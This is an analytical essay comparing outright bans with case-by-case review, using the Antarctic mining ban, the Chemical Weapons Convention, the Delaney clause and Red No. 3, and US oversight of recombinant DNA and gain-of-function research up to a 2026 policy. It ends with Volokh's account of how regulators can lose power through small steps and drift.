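The exception for scientific research is the weak point, because a geologist and an oil company may want to drill the same hole. Deihl reports that eight countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, had been searching for oil under the guise of science during an earlier moratorium on commercial exploration. Officials have to judge a survey's purpose to decide whether it is research.

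Commercial pressure on the ban has been weak. When governments negotiated the Protocol, nobody knew of a deposit in Antarctica worth mining. One estimate put 45 billion barrels of oil under the Ross Sea, of which companies might extract 15 billion, but nobody could check it without more drilling. The water there was ten to twenty times deeper than where companies had drilled in the Arctic, the icebergs were enormous, and the equipment would have had to run for nine months of the year without maintenance from the surface. The governments gave up a doubtful prospect and have lost little by obeying the ban since. In 2016 they reaffirmed it and declared that they would keep it "as a matter of highest priority". A large, profitable find would test that promise far more than anything has so far.

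### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but allowed countries to keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also forbids countries to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile them. The convention cannot rely only on a list of banned substances, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses and chemists can invent new poisons.

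Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published online by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a weapon by its purpose. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the type and quantity must fit the permitted purpose. A tonne of poisonous gas is legal in a factory that uses it to make plastics, but it is a weapon if the owner intends to put it in shells. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this approach the "general purpose criterion".

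The definition keeps the ban from becoming under-inclusive as chemistry advances, because it covers a new poison as soon as somebody makes it for use as a weapon. But inspectors can't always tell a violation by looking, so they have to infer intentions from quantities, equipment and documents. In Kaplow's terms, the ban is therefore much like a standard. Officials may decide only whether a chemical is a weapon, however, and can't allow a chemical weapon because they think it is worth having.

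The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas and similar riot control agents only for certain purposes. In Article I, countries promise not to use them "as a method of warfare", according to the English text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. Police may fire a canister at rioters, but soldiers who fire the same canister into an enemy trench break the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has removed more of the hazard itself than any other ban described here. Its members took 26 years to destroy their declared stocks. The United States had declared nearly 30,000 tonnes and Russia roughly 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. On July 7, 2023, a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition, which was also the last that any member had declared. In all, inspectors verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW,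 2023). The convention had 193 members at the time, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside it.

The inspectors could count only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013, shortly after a poison gas attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 civilians. It handed over a stockpile for destruction but kept some weapons back. In May 2026, about a year and a half after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, OPCW staff working with the new government discovered a large quantity of undeclared weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW staff verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. The new government says it has given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents and access to sites that inspectors could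 not enter before. The hidden weapons prove a violation, but that proof came only after the government that hid them had fallen.

The case against Russia rests more on national investigations. Britain accuses it of using Novichok, a military nerve agent, in a 2018 attack in England that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, and against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, added that Russia had "highly likely" poisoned Navalny with the toxin epibatidine in 2024, and that it was systematically using riot control agents in Ukraine. Russia rejects the accusations.

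In November 2026 Ukraine published a report on the use of riot control agents there. OPCW staff confirmed that the report's methods met OPCW standards, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain then asked other countries to support an independent OPCW inquiry into who was responsible. Although nearly every country has accepted the ban, it still depends on governments being willing to name a country that breaks it.

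Deadlines for destroying weapons also slip. Japan has to destroy the chemical weapons its army left in China during the Second World War. Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports China's complaint that Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss the next, in 2027. These munitions are a much smaller danger than the American and Russian arsenals were. The convention has been very effective against large stocks that governments were willing to give up, but much less effective against small quantities that a government wanted to keep.

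### Cancer-causing additives

The Delaney clause is named after James Delaney, a New York congressman whose wife was being treated for cancer when Congress revised the law on food additives in 1958. He insisted on a provision that no additive is safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress extended the ban to colourings in 1960. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told Congress that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He said that if scientists found out how, the government would ask Congress for permission to use the knowledge.

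The clause is part of a licensing system. For other hazards, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers how much of each additive people will consume, what else they consume and how wide a safety margin to leave. The applicant must establish a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. But once the FDA finds that an additive causes cancer in people or animals, it must refuse approval without weighing those factors.

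By the 1980s toxicologists could estimate very small risks, and the FDA wanted to use the estimates. According to the Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, in June 1985 the agency replaced the long-standing rule of no risk with one of minimal risk, though the statute had not changed. In 1986 it approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to a user at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA proposed to ignore any risk below one in a million.

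The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the risks were trivial. It compared a one-in-a-million risk to that of eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural poison, every 250 days. But the judges found, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for minimal risks. They pointed out that a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other poisoning, which would make people less safe.

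The case also shows a strength of fixed bans. The clause was so plain that a private group could prove in court that the agency had departed from it. The FDA (1988) then withdrew its approval of Red No. 19. If the law had only required the FDA to decide what was reasonably safe, Public Citizen would have had to show that the agency's scientists were unreasonable, and given these figures it would almost certainly have lost.

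The judges' reading of the clause did not make anyone apply it. Red No. 3, the dye that makes maraschino cherries bright red, had two separate legal histories:

| Year | In cosmetics and drugs for the skin | In food and drugs that people swallow |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Provisional approval until tests are complete | Provisional approval until tests are complete |
| 1969 | Industry applies for permanent approval | FDA grants permanent approval |
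| 1983 | Outside experts find convincing evidence that the dye causes cancer in rats | The same finding applies |
| 1990 | FDA refuses permanent approval, and use ends | Approval stands |
| 1992 | | FDA announces that it will withdraw approval, then does not |
| 2025 | | FDA orders withdrawal, from January 2027 for food and January 2028 for drugs |

Even the cosmetic ban came slowly. In 1977 the FDA called for new studies of the dye, due by 1981, and later moved the deadline to 1983. Once the studies were in, it repeatedly postponed its decision. The FDA's *Color Additives; Denial of Petition for Listing of FD&C Red No. 3* (1990) lists nine short extensions between November 1983 and April 1985 alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State's Fruit Growers Fight Red-Dye Ban*, the agency moved to ban the dye in 1984, but Margaret Heckler, then the health secretary, overruled it.

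When the FDA tried again to ban the dye in 1989, fruit growers went to Congress. They feared that a ban in lipstick would lead to one in canned cherries, and pear growers alone expected to lose up to $220 million a year if shoppers stopped buying fruit cocktail. A House committee approved an instruction to the FDA to carry out a long study before removing the dye. It put the instruction in the report accompanying a spending bill, where few people would see it, and a lawyer for Public Citizen's litigation group called it "an end-run around the democratic process". The FDA still ended the cosmetic uses the following February, but growers could use the dye in cherries for another 35 years.

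The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a campaign group, blames the delay on pressure from the cherry industry, while the FDA's *FD&C Red No. 3* cites the resources the agency would have needed to withdraw the approval. Both explanations could be true. A third is that FDA officials came to think the dye was harmless, and people are slow to spend scarce staff time enforcing a rule they believe is pointless. An over-inclusive ban may therefore be especially likely to go unenforced.

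The same clause applied to the dye in cosmetics and in food, but its effect also depended on what happened if the FDA did nothing. The approval for cosmetics was provisional and would lapse unless the FDA extended it at each deadline. The approval for food was permanent, so the dye would stay on sale unless the FDA started the process of removing it and saw it through. Emily Broad Leib, a food law expert at Harvard quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The FDA knew long ago that red dye No. 3 causes cancer*, thinks the clause probably works much better on new substances than on those already in food.

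CSPI and other groups petitioned the FDA in 2022 to apply the clause. The agency's 180-day deadline to respond passed in May 2023, and it had still not ruled in November 2024, when CSPI complained in its *Request for immediate action on the color additive petition* (2024). The FDA issued its order in January 2025, concluding that Red No. 3 met its ordinary safety standard but that the agency had to ban the dye anyway, "as a matter of law" (Federal Register, 2025).

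The dye had caused thyroid tumours in male rats whose food was 4% dye. It appears to do so by raising a hormone to which rats are much more sensitive than people. Tests on female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs did not show cancer. The FDA estimated that the heaviest consumers took in 0.25 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight, while male rats showed no harmful thyroid effect at 35.8 milligrams, over 140 times as much. Companies argued that the agency could use scientific judgment to find that the clause did not apply. The FDA replied that it had no choice, given the finding in rats.

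Synthetic myrcene is an odder example than Red No. 3. In 2018 the FDA withdrew its approval of this flavouring, which had caused tumours in rats and mice at doses about 813,000 times what a typical American consumed. The food supply contained about 16,500 times as much natural myrcene, from mangoes, citrus juice and herbs, but the Delaney Clause does not cover natural carcinogens. It also does not cover additives that harm the kidneys or nervous system without causing cancer, which go through the ordinary review.

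Congress has narrowed the clause. It made an exception for drugs given to livestock if tests find no residue in the meat. In 1992 an appeals court applied the clause strictly to pesticides in processed food, and in 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from it. Congress has not changed the wording for additives and dyes, although its own auditors advised it in 1981 to update the clause.

Critics want Congress to go further. Samuels, in *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause*, argues that the clause was written when little was known about how cancer develops, and that modern risk assessment should replace it. Food industry scientists have added that banning substances the FDA calls safe makes people distrust both the agency and their food. Defenders answer that nobody needs a carcinogen in a cake. This is a fair argument about a dye, because other colours are available and little is lost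 if the ban is mistaken, but it would be a weak argument about a medicine.

The ban has not yet taken effect in food. A company that uses Red No. 3 to check that medicated animal feed is evenly mixed objected to the order, and the objection automatically suspended it. The FDA rejected the objection and confirmed the original dates, according to The Daily Intake's *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations*. In July 2025 the FDA (2025) asked manufacturers to stop using the dye early, but they may legally add it to food until January 15, 2027, and shops may sell food made before then.

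## What happened when research on dangerous organisms moved between bans and review?

American rules on altering organisms in the laboratory have gone from a ban to review and back to a ban, so they offer evidence on both. Scientists asked for the first ban themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One kind could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other involved genes from viruses that cause cancer or other diseases in animals. No law backed the request, but scientists seem to have respected it.

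The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and it called for the international meeting that took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The scientists at Asilomar agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the risk. The NIH based its June 1976 guidelines on that approach. They forbade six classes of experiment, including work with genes from the most dangerous germs or genes for potent toxins, any release of an altered organism into the environment, and giving microbes resistance to useful drugs that they would not acquire naturally. All other experiments needed one of four levels of physical containment, and riskier work also had to use microbes too weak to survive well outside the laboratory.

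The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so they bound only institutions that received it. Other federal agencies adopted them, and companies generally followed them voluntarily. In the late 1970s, Congress debated bills that would have covered everyone but passed none of them.

The NIH began to relax the rules within three years. Tests suggested that the weakened bacteria were much less likely to survive or cause disease than people had feared, and no accident suggested otherwise. A revision in December 1978 exempted many experiments and let the NIH director make case-by-case exceptions to the ban, after public notice and advice from the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. In 1982, six years after the ban began, the NIH dropped the prohibitions but still required the committee's review and the director's approval for a short list of experiments.

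Sunstein's idea that a temporary ban is an option, useful only if information arrives in the meantime, fits this episode well. The guidelines stopped a small part of the research, and the rest produced the evidence the NIH needed. But most of the people judging that evidence were biologists who wanted the work to continue. Much of the testing also used one weakened laboratory bacterium, so it provided little evidence about the risk of altering germs that already cause disease.

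### The end of the committee's case reviews

In the 1980s the committee turned to gene therapy, which treats patients by altering their genes, and examined proposed trials one by one at public meetings. Its role then shrank in stages. In 1997 the NIH gave up the power to approve these trials, leaving the decision to the FDA, but the committee still discussed new kinds of trial in public. From 2016 it reviewed only exceptional cases. In August 2018 the NIH proposed ending its review of individual protocols, and it did so in April 2019. The committee got a new name and the general task of advising on emerging biotechnology.

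One critic called this a "quiet death", which fits in some ways, since the committee lost its main work in small administrative steps over two decades. In 1999 a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial. His death led to Senate hearings and drew wide attention to the committee's oversight, but the NIH later reduced the committee's role anyway. The FDA still had to authorise each trial, but it examines applications in confidence, so the public lost a place to hear experts argue about a particular experiment before a patient took part.

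The other reading is that the NIH retired a procedure that had served its purpose. It published the proposal and accepted public comments for 60 days. It argued that gene therapy had become familiar, that most protocols no longer needed public review, and that the FDA and local biosafety committees would still examine them. No trial escaped safety review because of the change, and the NIH was probably right about most protocols. The loss would matter if officials failed to recognise an unusual trial, because the committee had been where outsiders could point that out.

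The NIH has proposed replacing the 1976 guidelines, which have been amended many times. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy on all "biohazards", including genetically altered organisms and natural germs that cause human disease. The policy would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money, whoever pays for the project. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), institutions would sign an assurance of compliance, valid for four years, instead of filing annual updates on their biosafety committees. The NIH accepted comments until October 19, 2026.

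### The 2014 pause and the 2017 panel

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property, and most of it is routine. The dispute is about work that could make a germ deadlier or better at spreading. It became a public issue in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Supporters say such work helps scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Opponents fear that an accident could start a pandemic.

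In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause allowed exceptions, and the NIH later let roughly half of the projects it had stopped resume. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH policy official, told a Senate committee that the White House had also ordered two expert groups to examine the whole system after the 2014 incidents. She said officials had been revising the system for more than twenty years.

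The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for reviewing projects case by case, usually called P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight). NIH staff referred a proposal to an HHS panel if they thought it might create or use an enhanced version of a pathogen that was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. The panel applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question, and then advised the funding agency. The framework did not cover surveillance of natural germs or vaccine development.

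The panel reviewed only three projects in its first five years. Its members were federal officials with expertise in fields such as biosafety, ethics, law and public health, but the department did not publish their names or their deliberations. The public learned from a February 2019 report in *Science* that the panel had cleared the kind of bird flu work that had caused the original dispute.

In *Lawmakers Must Pass The Risky Research Review Act*, Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter control, calls the framework "toothless". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, cites a 2021 *Washington Post* report that NIH leaders had stripped the panel of its power to block projects, though the framework was advisory in any case. The outlet's account of how NIH leaders lobbied against a stricter policy carries less weight because it relies on an unnamed former insider.

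Three referrals in five years could mean that scientists had mostly stopped proposing such experiments, or that NIH staff referred too few of them. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell which. The difference matters because a panel can only stop projects that staff refer to it. Suppose, in the earlier hypothetical example of 200 applications with four dangerous ones, that staff refer half of the dangerous projects and the panel stops 90% of those. The system then stops only 45% of the dangerous projects, and the loss needed to justify a ban (a dangerous project's chance of catastrophe times its cost) falls from $49 billion to $4.9 billion. A government defending case-by-case review therefore has to show both that its staff refer the right projects and that its experts judge them well.

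The definition was another weak point. It covered only germs likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, but Covid-19 did enormous harm with a low fatality rate. Zimmer and Mueller (2022), reporting for *The New York Times*, describe a draft proposal from federal biosecurity advisers to extend review to pathogens that kill a smaller share of the people they infect. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had pushed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, told them the draft made some important advances but left a lot unaddressed.

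### A policy that never took effect, and an order that ran late

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy, to take effect a year later, that combined the review of enhanced pathogens with older rules on "dual-use" research, which is legitimate work whose results could be used to make a weapon. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which carries a report from *Science*, describes the new rules as covering more experiments than before but fewer than a proposal from the previous year that had worried many scientists. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), research on extinct pathogens would be among the work scrutinized most closely, and the White House asked institutions with any federal life-science funding to apply similar oversight to privately funded work.

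The government never tested the 2024 policy. The new Trump administration put it on hold in January 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that the 2017 framework would still apply in the meantime. Many of the biosafety officers who were supposed to apply the new policy had found its wording ambiguous and short on practical detail.

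On May 5, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which replaced review with a halt. The order defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that enhances its ability to cause disease or increases its transmissibility, according to the University of Maine. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that within days the NIH refused to consider new grants for such research. The NIH also moved to end support for such work abroad in "countries of concern", such as China, or where oversight was inadequate, and to suspend the rest until a permanent policy was ready.

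Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts thought its wording was so vague and broad that it could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefit.

The order gave the White House science office 120 days, until early September 2025, to replace the 2024 policy, but the permanent replacement came more than ten months late. A strategy for privately funded research was due within 180 days, around the start of November 2025, and in July 2026 the government was still leaving the matter to a working group.

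The temporary halt was stricter than the permanent rule was meant to be, because the government had not yet created a panel to which scientists with suspended projects could apply. The NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of a *Science* report. About half were on tuberculosis, which experts don't usually see as a likely source of a dangerous epidemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses.

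### What the 2026 policy forbids

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date July 20, and the administration released it eight days later. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier ones, including the 2017 guidance, and it bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To count as dangerous, research with a biological agent must meet two conditions. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

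1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or a vaccine's protection against it;
3. making it resist useful treatments or preventive measures, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

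The second condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Without this condition the ban would be far too broad, because plenty of ordinary research involves changing which cells a harmless virus can enter.

Research that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes, with the same serious consequences, falls into a second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Federal agencies may fund it after an independent panel has reviewed it to make sure it isn't in the banned category. The policy therefore combines a ban with case-by-case review of research that might fall under the ban.

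"Biological agent" covers almost any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a person, animal, plant or natural resource. Earlier policies mostly started from lists of named pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of biology societies, describes a shift to an approach based on the possible consequences of research. Like the purpose-based definition in the chemical weapons ban, this approach covers a new pathogen as soon as someone discovers it.

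The policy has few real exceptions. It does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures against bioterrorism. It does not cover purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but the ban or the review applies once a proposal includes making the designed organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy calls for monitoring AI in this field but does not ban its use. In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, officials may ask the panel for an expedited review if the potential benefits exceed the risks, but this does not lift the ban. The panel must be able to finish such a review within 30 days instead of the usual target of 90.

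### How much judgement "dangerous" contains

Officials present the policy as a clear rule. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a web page from ASPR, the preparedness agency within HHS, says the policy turns several complex and "subjective" policies into "a single, clear standard". NIH director Jay Bhattacharya calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

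It is the first ban under that name, but the 1976 guidelines also forbade spreading resistance to useful drugs. The NIH replaced that ban with review in 1982, and a broader version is now the third of the seven outcomes. The older ban was easier to apply because it described what scientists would do, whereas the new one depends mainly on what officials expect to happen afterwards.

| Words in the policy | What depends on them | How the policy defines them |
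|---|---|---|
| "substantial risk of achieving" an outcome | Whether a project is banned or goes to the panel | No definition |
| "could potentially result in" an outcome | Whether a project goes to the panel or through ordinary funding | The closest definition, of "has the potential", requires a "non-trivial likelihood" in experts' eyes and leaves out the highly unlikely |
| "significant negative societal consequences" | Whether either category applies at all | A substantially negative effect on public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, such as a surge of patients that impairs hospitals |

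None of these terms has a numerical definition. Two experts could agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible, but one might call that a non-trivial likelihood and send the project to the panel, while the other might call it a substantial risk and refuse it.

A footnote to the definition adds even more discretion by saying that any contribution to medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the possible harm. This part of the policy therefore works like a review. A scientist whose project has a substantial risk of a listed outcome could still argue that it isn't "dangerous" because it might produce a treatment.

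The ban is most definite about mirror organisms and extinct pathogens. A mirror organism would be a microbe built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one, but some scientists fear that it could threaten life of every kind. The policy counts creating one as an example of making an agent more harmful. Recreating an extinct pathogen, as scientists did with the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, is similarly easy to recognise. In both cases an official mostly needs to identify the project and doesn't have to estimate a probability. A ban also has the fewest drawbacks in these cases, though some scientists think that banning mirror life is premature.

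Funding agencies will write guidance that determines much of what the vaguer terms mean. The policy sets the deadline for that guidance at 120 days in one place and 180 in another, and the White House has the final say on how agencies put the policy into effect. A future administration could therefore use guidance to widen or narrow the ban considerably without changing the definition.

### Who decides, and who pays

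The lead researcher on each funding application makes the first decision, and must state in writing whether the proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous. If it may be either, a review body of at least five members at the researcher's institution helps analyse its risks and benefits. Another official there certifies that the application is truthful. The funding agency checks the answers and sends borderline proposals to a single government-wide panel, the Independent Third-Party Review Body. The panel must include experts in fields such as biosafety, law enforcement, ethics and medicine, and the government must name them and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

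This partly answers complaints about the 2017 panel, whose members were anonymous. The new panel must also report its recommendations every year, except for sensitive details. In *The Wall Street Journal*, Bhattacharya compared the old arrangement to letting agencies mark their own homework. But the new panel only recommends, and the agency that wants to fund the work still decides. The agencies also set up the panel. *Reason* reported that public oversight fully independent of the funding department would need an act of Congress.

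The panel, like its predecessor, mostly sees what others send it. If a researcher wrongly answers "no" and the agency doesn't notice, the project avoids review unless an audit finds it, and the panel may audit only up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. Researchers who discover that their work may have become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Penalties are meant to make up for the limited auditing. Those who break the rules can lose their current federal funding and their eligibility for new life sciences funding for up to five years. The threat makes honest scientists cautious about borderline work, and the extra assessment gives others a reason to describe such work as safe.

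The ban does not apply to most privately funded research. A university that receives federal funds must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions and report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous work funded from other sources. The policy encourages the university to stop such work but does not require it to. A company that takes no federal money doesn't have to report, though ignoring the policy could count against it if it later seeks a federal grant or contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that no general federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold, use and transfer certain listed agents and toxins.

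A project that moves to private funding counts toward e in the earlier formula, the share of dangerous projects that go ahead despite a ban, although its owner breaks no law. Few private funders may want to pay for an experiment the government calls dangerous, and moving one out of a federally supported university is difficult. But if even a modest share of projects move, the public loses the conditions that federal grants would have imposed. Congress could close the gap. The Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* supports a bill by Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, that would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Its writers had earlier called for an independent commission to take final authority over such grants away from the NIH, but that proposal, like the policy, concerned federal funding.

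### The scientists' objections and the officials' replies

Even some supporters of tighter control are unsure how the policy will work. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, as saying that possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought it was intended to discourage infectious disease research generally. Gronvall objected that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. This is a serious problem for a ban based on outcomes. The policy deals with it by requiring researchers to keep checking their results and stop if something unexpected happens, but by then the altered organism may already exist.

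The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the line between "dangerous" and "potential" ambiguous and complained that broad definitions come with a high penalty. In *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection control consultant Brenna Doran asked which gap in the existing safeguards a new committee would fill and who would choose its members.

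Part of the answer to Doran is that the old panel reviewed very few projects and outsiders couldn't check why. Officials have mostly answered the critics by stressing what remains legal. ASPR says on its page that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research or its publication. HHS, in a joint statement with other agencies, promised continued support for vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, and argued that scientific progress must never come at the expense of public safety. These assurances don't settle which research is restricted, and the 40 paused projects give scientists some reason to doubt that officials will keep the restrictions narrow.

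*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, urges agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria and apply them transparently. Such criteria would make it easier for researchers to predict whether their work would be approved, and harder for officials to change the standard quietly. But any precise criteria would miss some dangerous experiments that nobody had thought of. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson, who strongly supports the ban, welcomes flexible review of grey areas for this reason.

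The main disagreement is about how useful the forbidden research is. In an August 2026 newspaper commentary, Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued that the United States needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm* (2026) that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asked for a single example in which the dangerous kind had helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. He accepts that research on natural viruses is essential, and points out that when a hantavirus spread on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure the public because they had already studied it.

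His challenge is fair to people who want to make a virus more transmissible, but it is much less persuasive against the tuberculosis and antibody projects, which could save lives and seem unlikely to start a pandemic. Whether the 2026 ban protects people better than the 2017 review will depend heavily on whether the panel can separate these two kinds of research. The NIH's notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps all the flagged projects paused until the panel and the new guidance are in place.

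## How can a regulator lose power without the public noticing?

Officials can narrow the 2026 pathogen ban through guidance without changing its definition, and the NIH's gene therapy committee lost its main work through administrative steps over two decades. Changes like these seldom cause a public dispute, and legal scholars, political scientists and sociologists have each explained part of the reason.

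In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which a person might welcome, makes it materially more likely that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. This can happen even if A doesn't imply B and there is an obvious line between them, because other people can choose to draw the line somewhere else. Volokh's examples are mostly American disputes over guns, drugs and surveillance, and he did not study administrative agencies closely, but the same mechanisms can plausibly weaken a regulator.

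### Small steps

Suppose a regulator makes a chemical company inspect its storage tanks every four weeks. The company asks for five weeks, and two years later for six. The company cares about each extra week, but hardly anyone else will campaign over one. Volokh calls this small-change tolerance and gives several reasons for it. People have little time for policy and save it for big changes. On small matters they tend to defer to experts and officials. Reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series, and anyone who fights over a single week looks petty or extreme.

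It is easy to miss how much small cuts add up. Suppose engineers leave a safety margin of 100 units, and the regulator approves ten cuts of 10%, comparing each new margin only with the previous one. After five cuts the margin is 59 units, and after ten it is 35 (100 × 0.9¹⁰). Every applicant truthfully reported a cut of 10%. The cuts even look smaller over time, since the first removes 10 units and the tenth about 4. A regulator that limited the total cut to 20% of the original margin would have stopped after the second.

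The public may not see the change in the accident record either. Suppose each cut raises the yearly chance of a disaster at any one plant by half, starting from one in a million. After ten cuts the chance is about one in 17,000, or 58 times the original. A country with 100 such plants would still have a 94% chance of getting through the next decade without a disaster.

Small steps don't always escape attention. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of part of his article, Volokh points out that where people oppose any tax increase, a government might find it easier to raise a tax from 20% to 40% in one fight than in ten fights over 2 percentage points each. Small steps work best on subjects that few people follow, such as most technical safety rules.

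A first step can also make the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want simple cameras and 60% want cameras with face recognition, but 30% of the people who like cameras think they cost too much. Face recognition would get only 42% of the vote if it were proposed first. Simple cameras would get 56%, and once the city had paid for them, adding face recognition at no extra cost would get 60%. The people who wanted only simple cameras would have helped to bring in the face recognition they opposed. A regulator could lose its inspections in the same way if it built a system for companies to send in their own safety readings alongside them. Once the system was running, a finance ministry could propose replacing the inspections at almost no cost.

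People also treat the law as evidence of what is right or safe. Suppose a country has always kept chlorine stores a kilometre from houses, and then permits one at 500 metres. Ten years later, a planner who knows little about chlorine may cite 500 metres as the safe distance because experts once allowed it. Volokh calls this an attitude-altering slope. He thinks it is most likely when the subject is complex, few people already feel strongly about it, and the public trusts the institutions in charge.

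Permitting an activity can also create more supporters of looser rules, which Volokh calls a political-power slope. Suppose 10% of a region's voters depend on an industry. If 90% of those voters and 45% of everyone else want looser rules, total support is 49.5%. If new permits then raise the industry's share of voters to 12%, support rises to 50.4%, although neither group has changed its views.

### When the rules stay the same

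A regulator can lose power while its rules stay the same. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) uses the word "drift" for changes in a policy's effect that happen without significant changes in its structure. Suppose a law passed in 1985 sets the maximum fine for hiding a safety fault at $100,000. After forty years of 3% annual inflation, the fine has lost about 70% of its value. If the number of plants has doubled and the number of inspectors hasn't changed, each plant also gets half as many visits.

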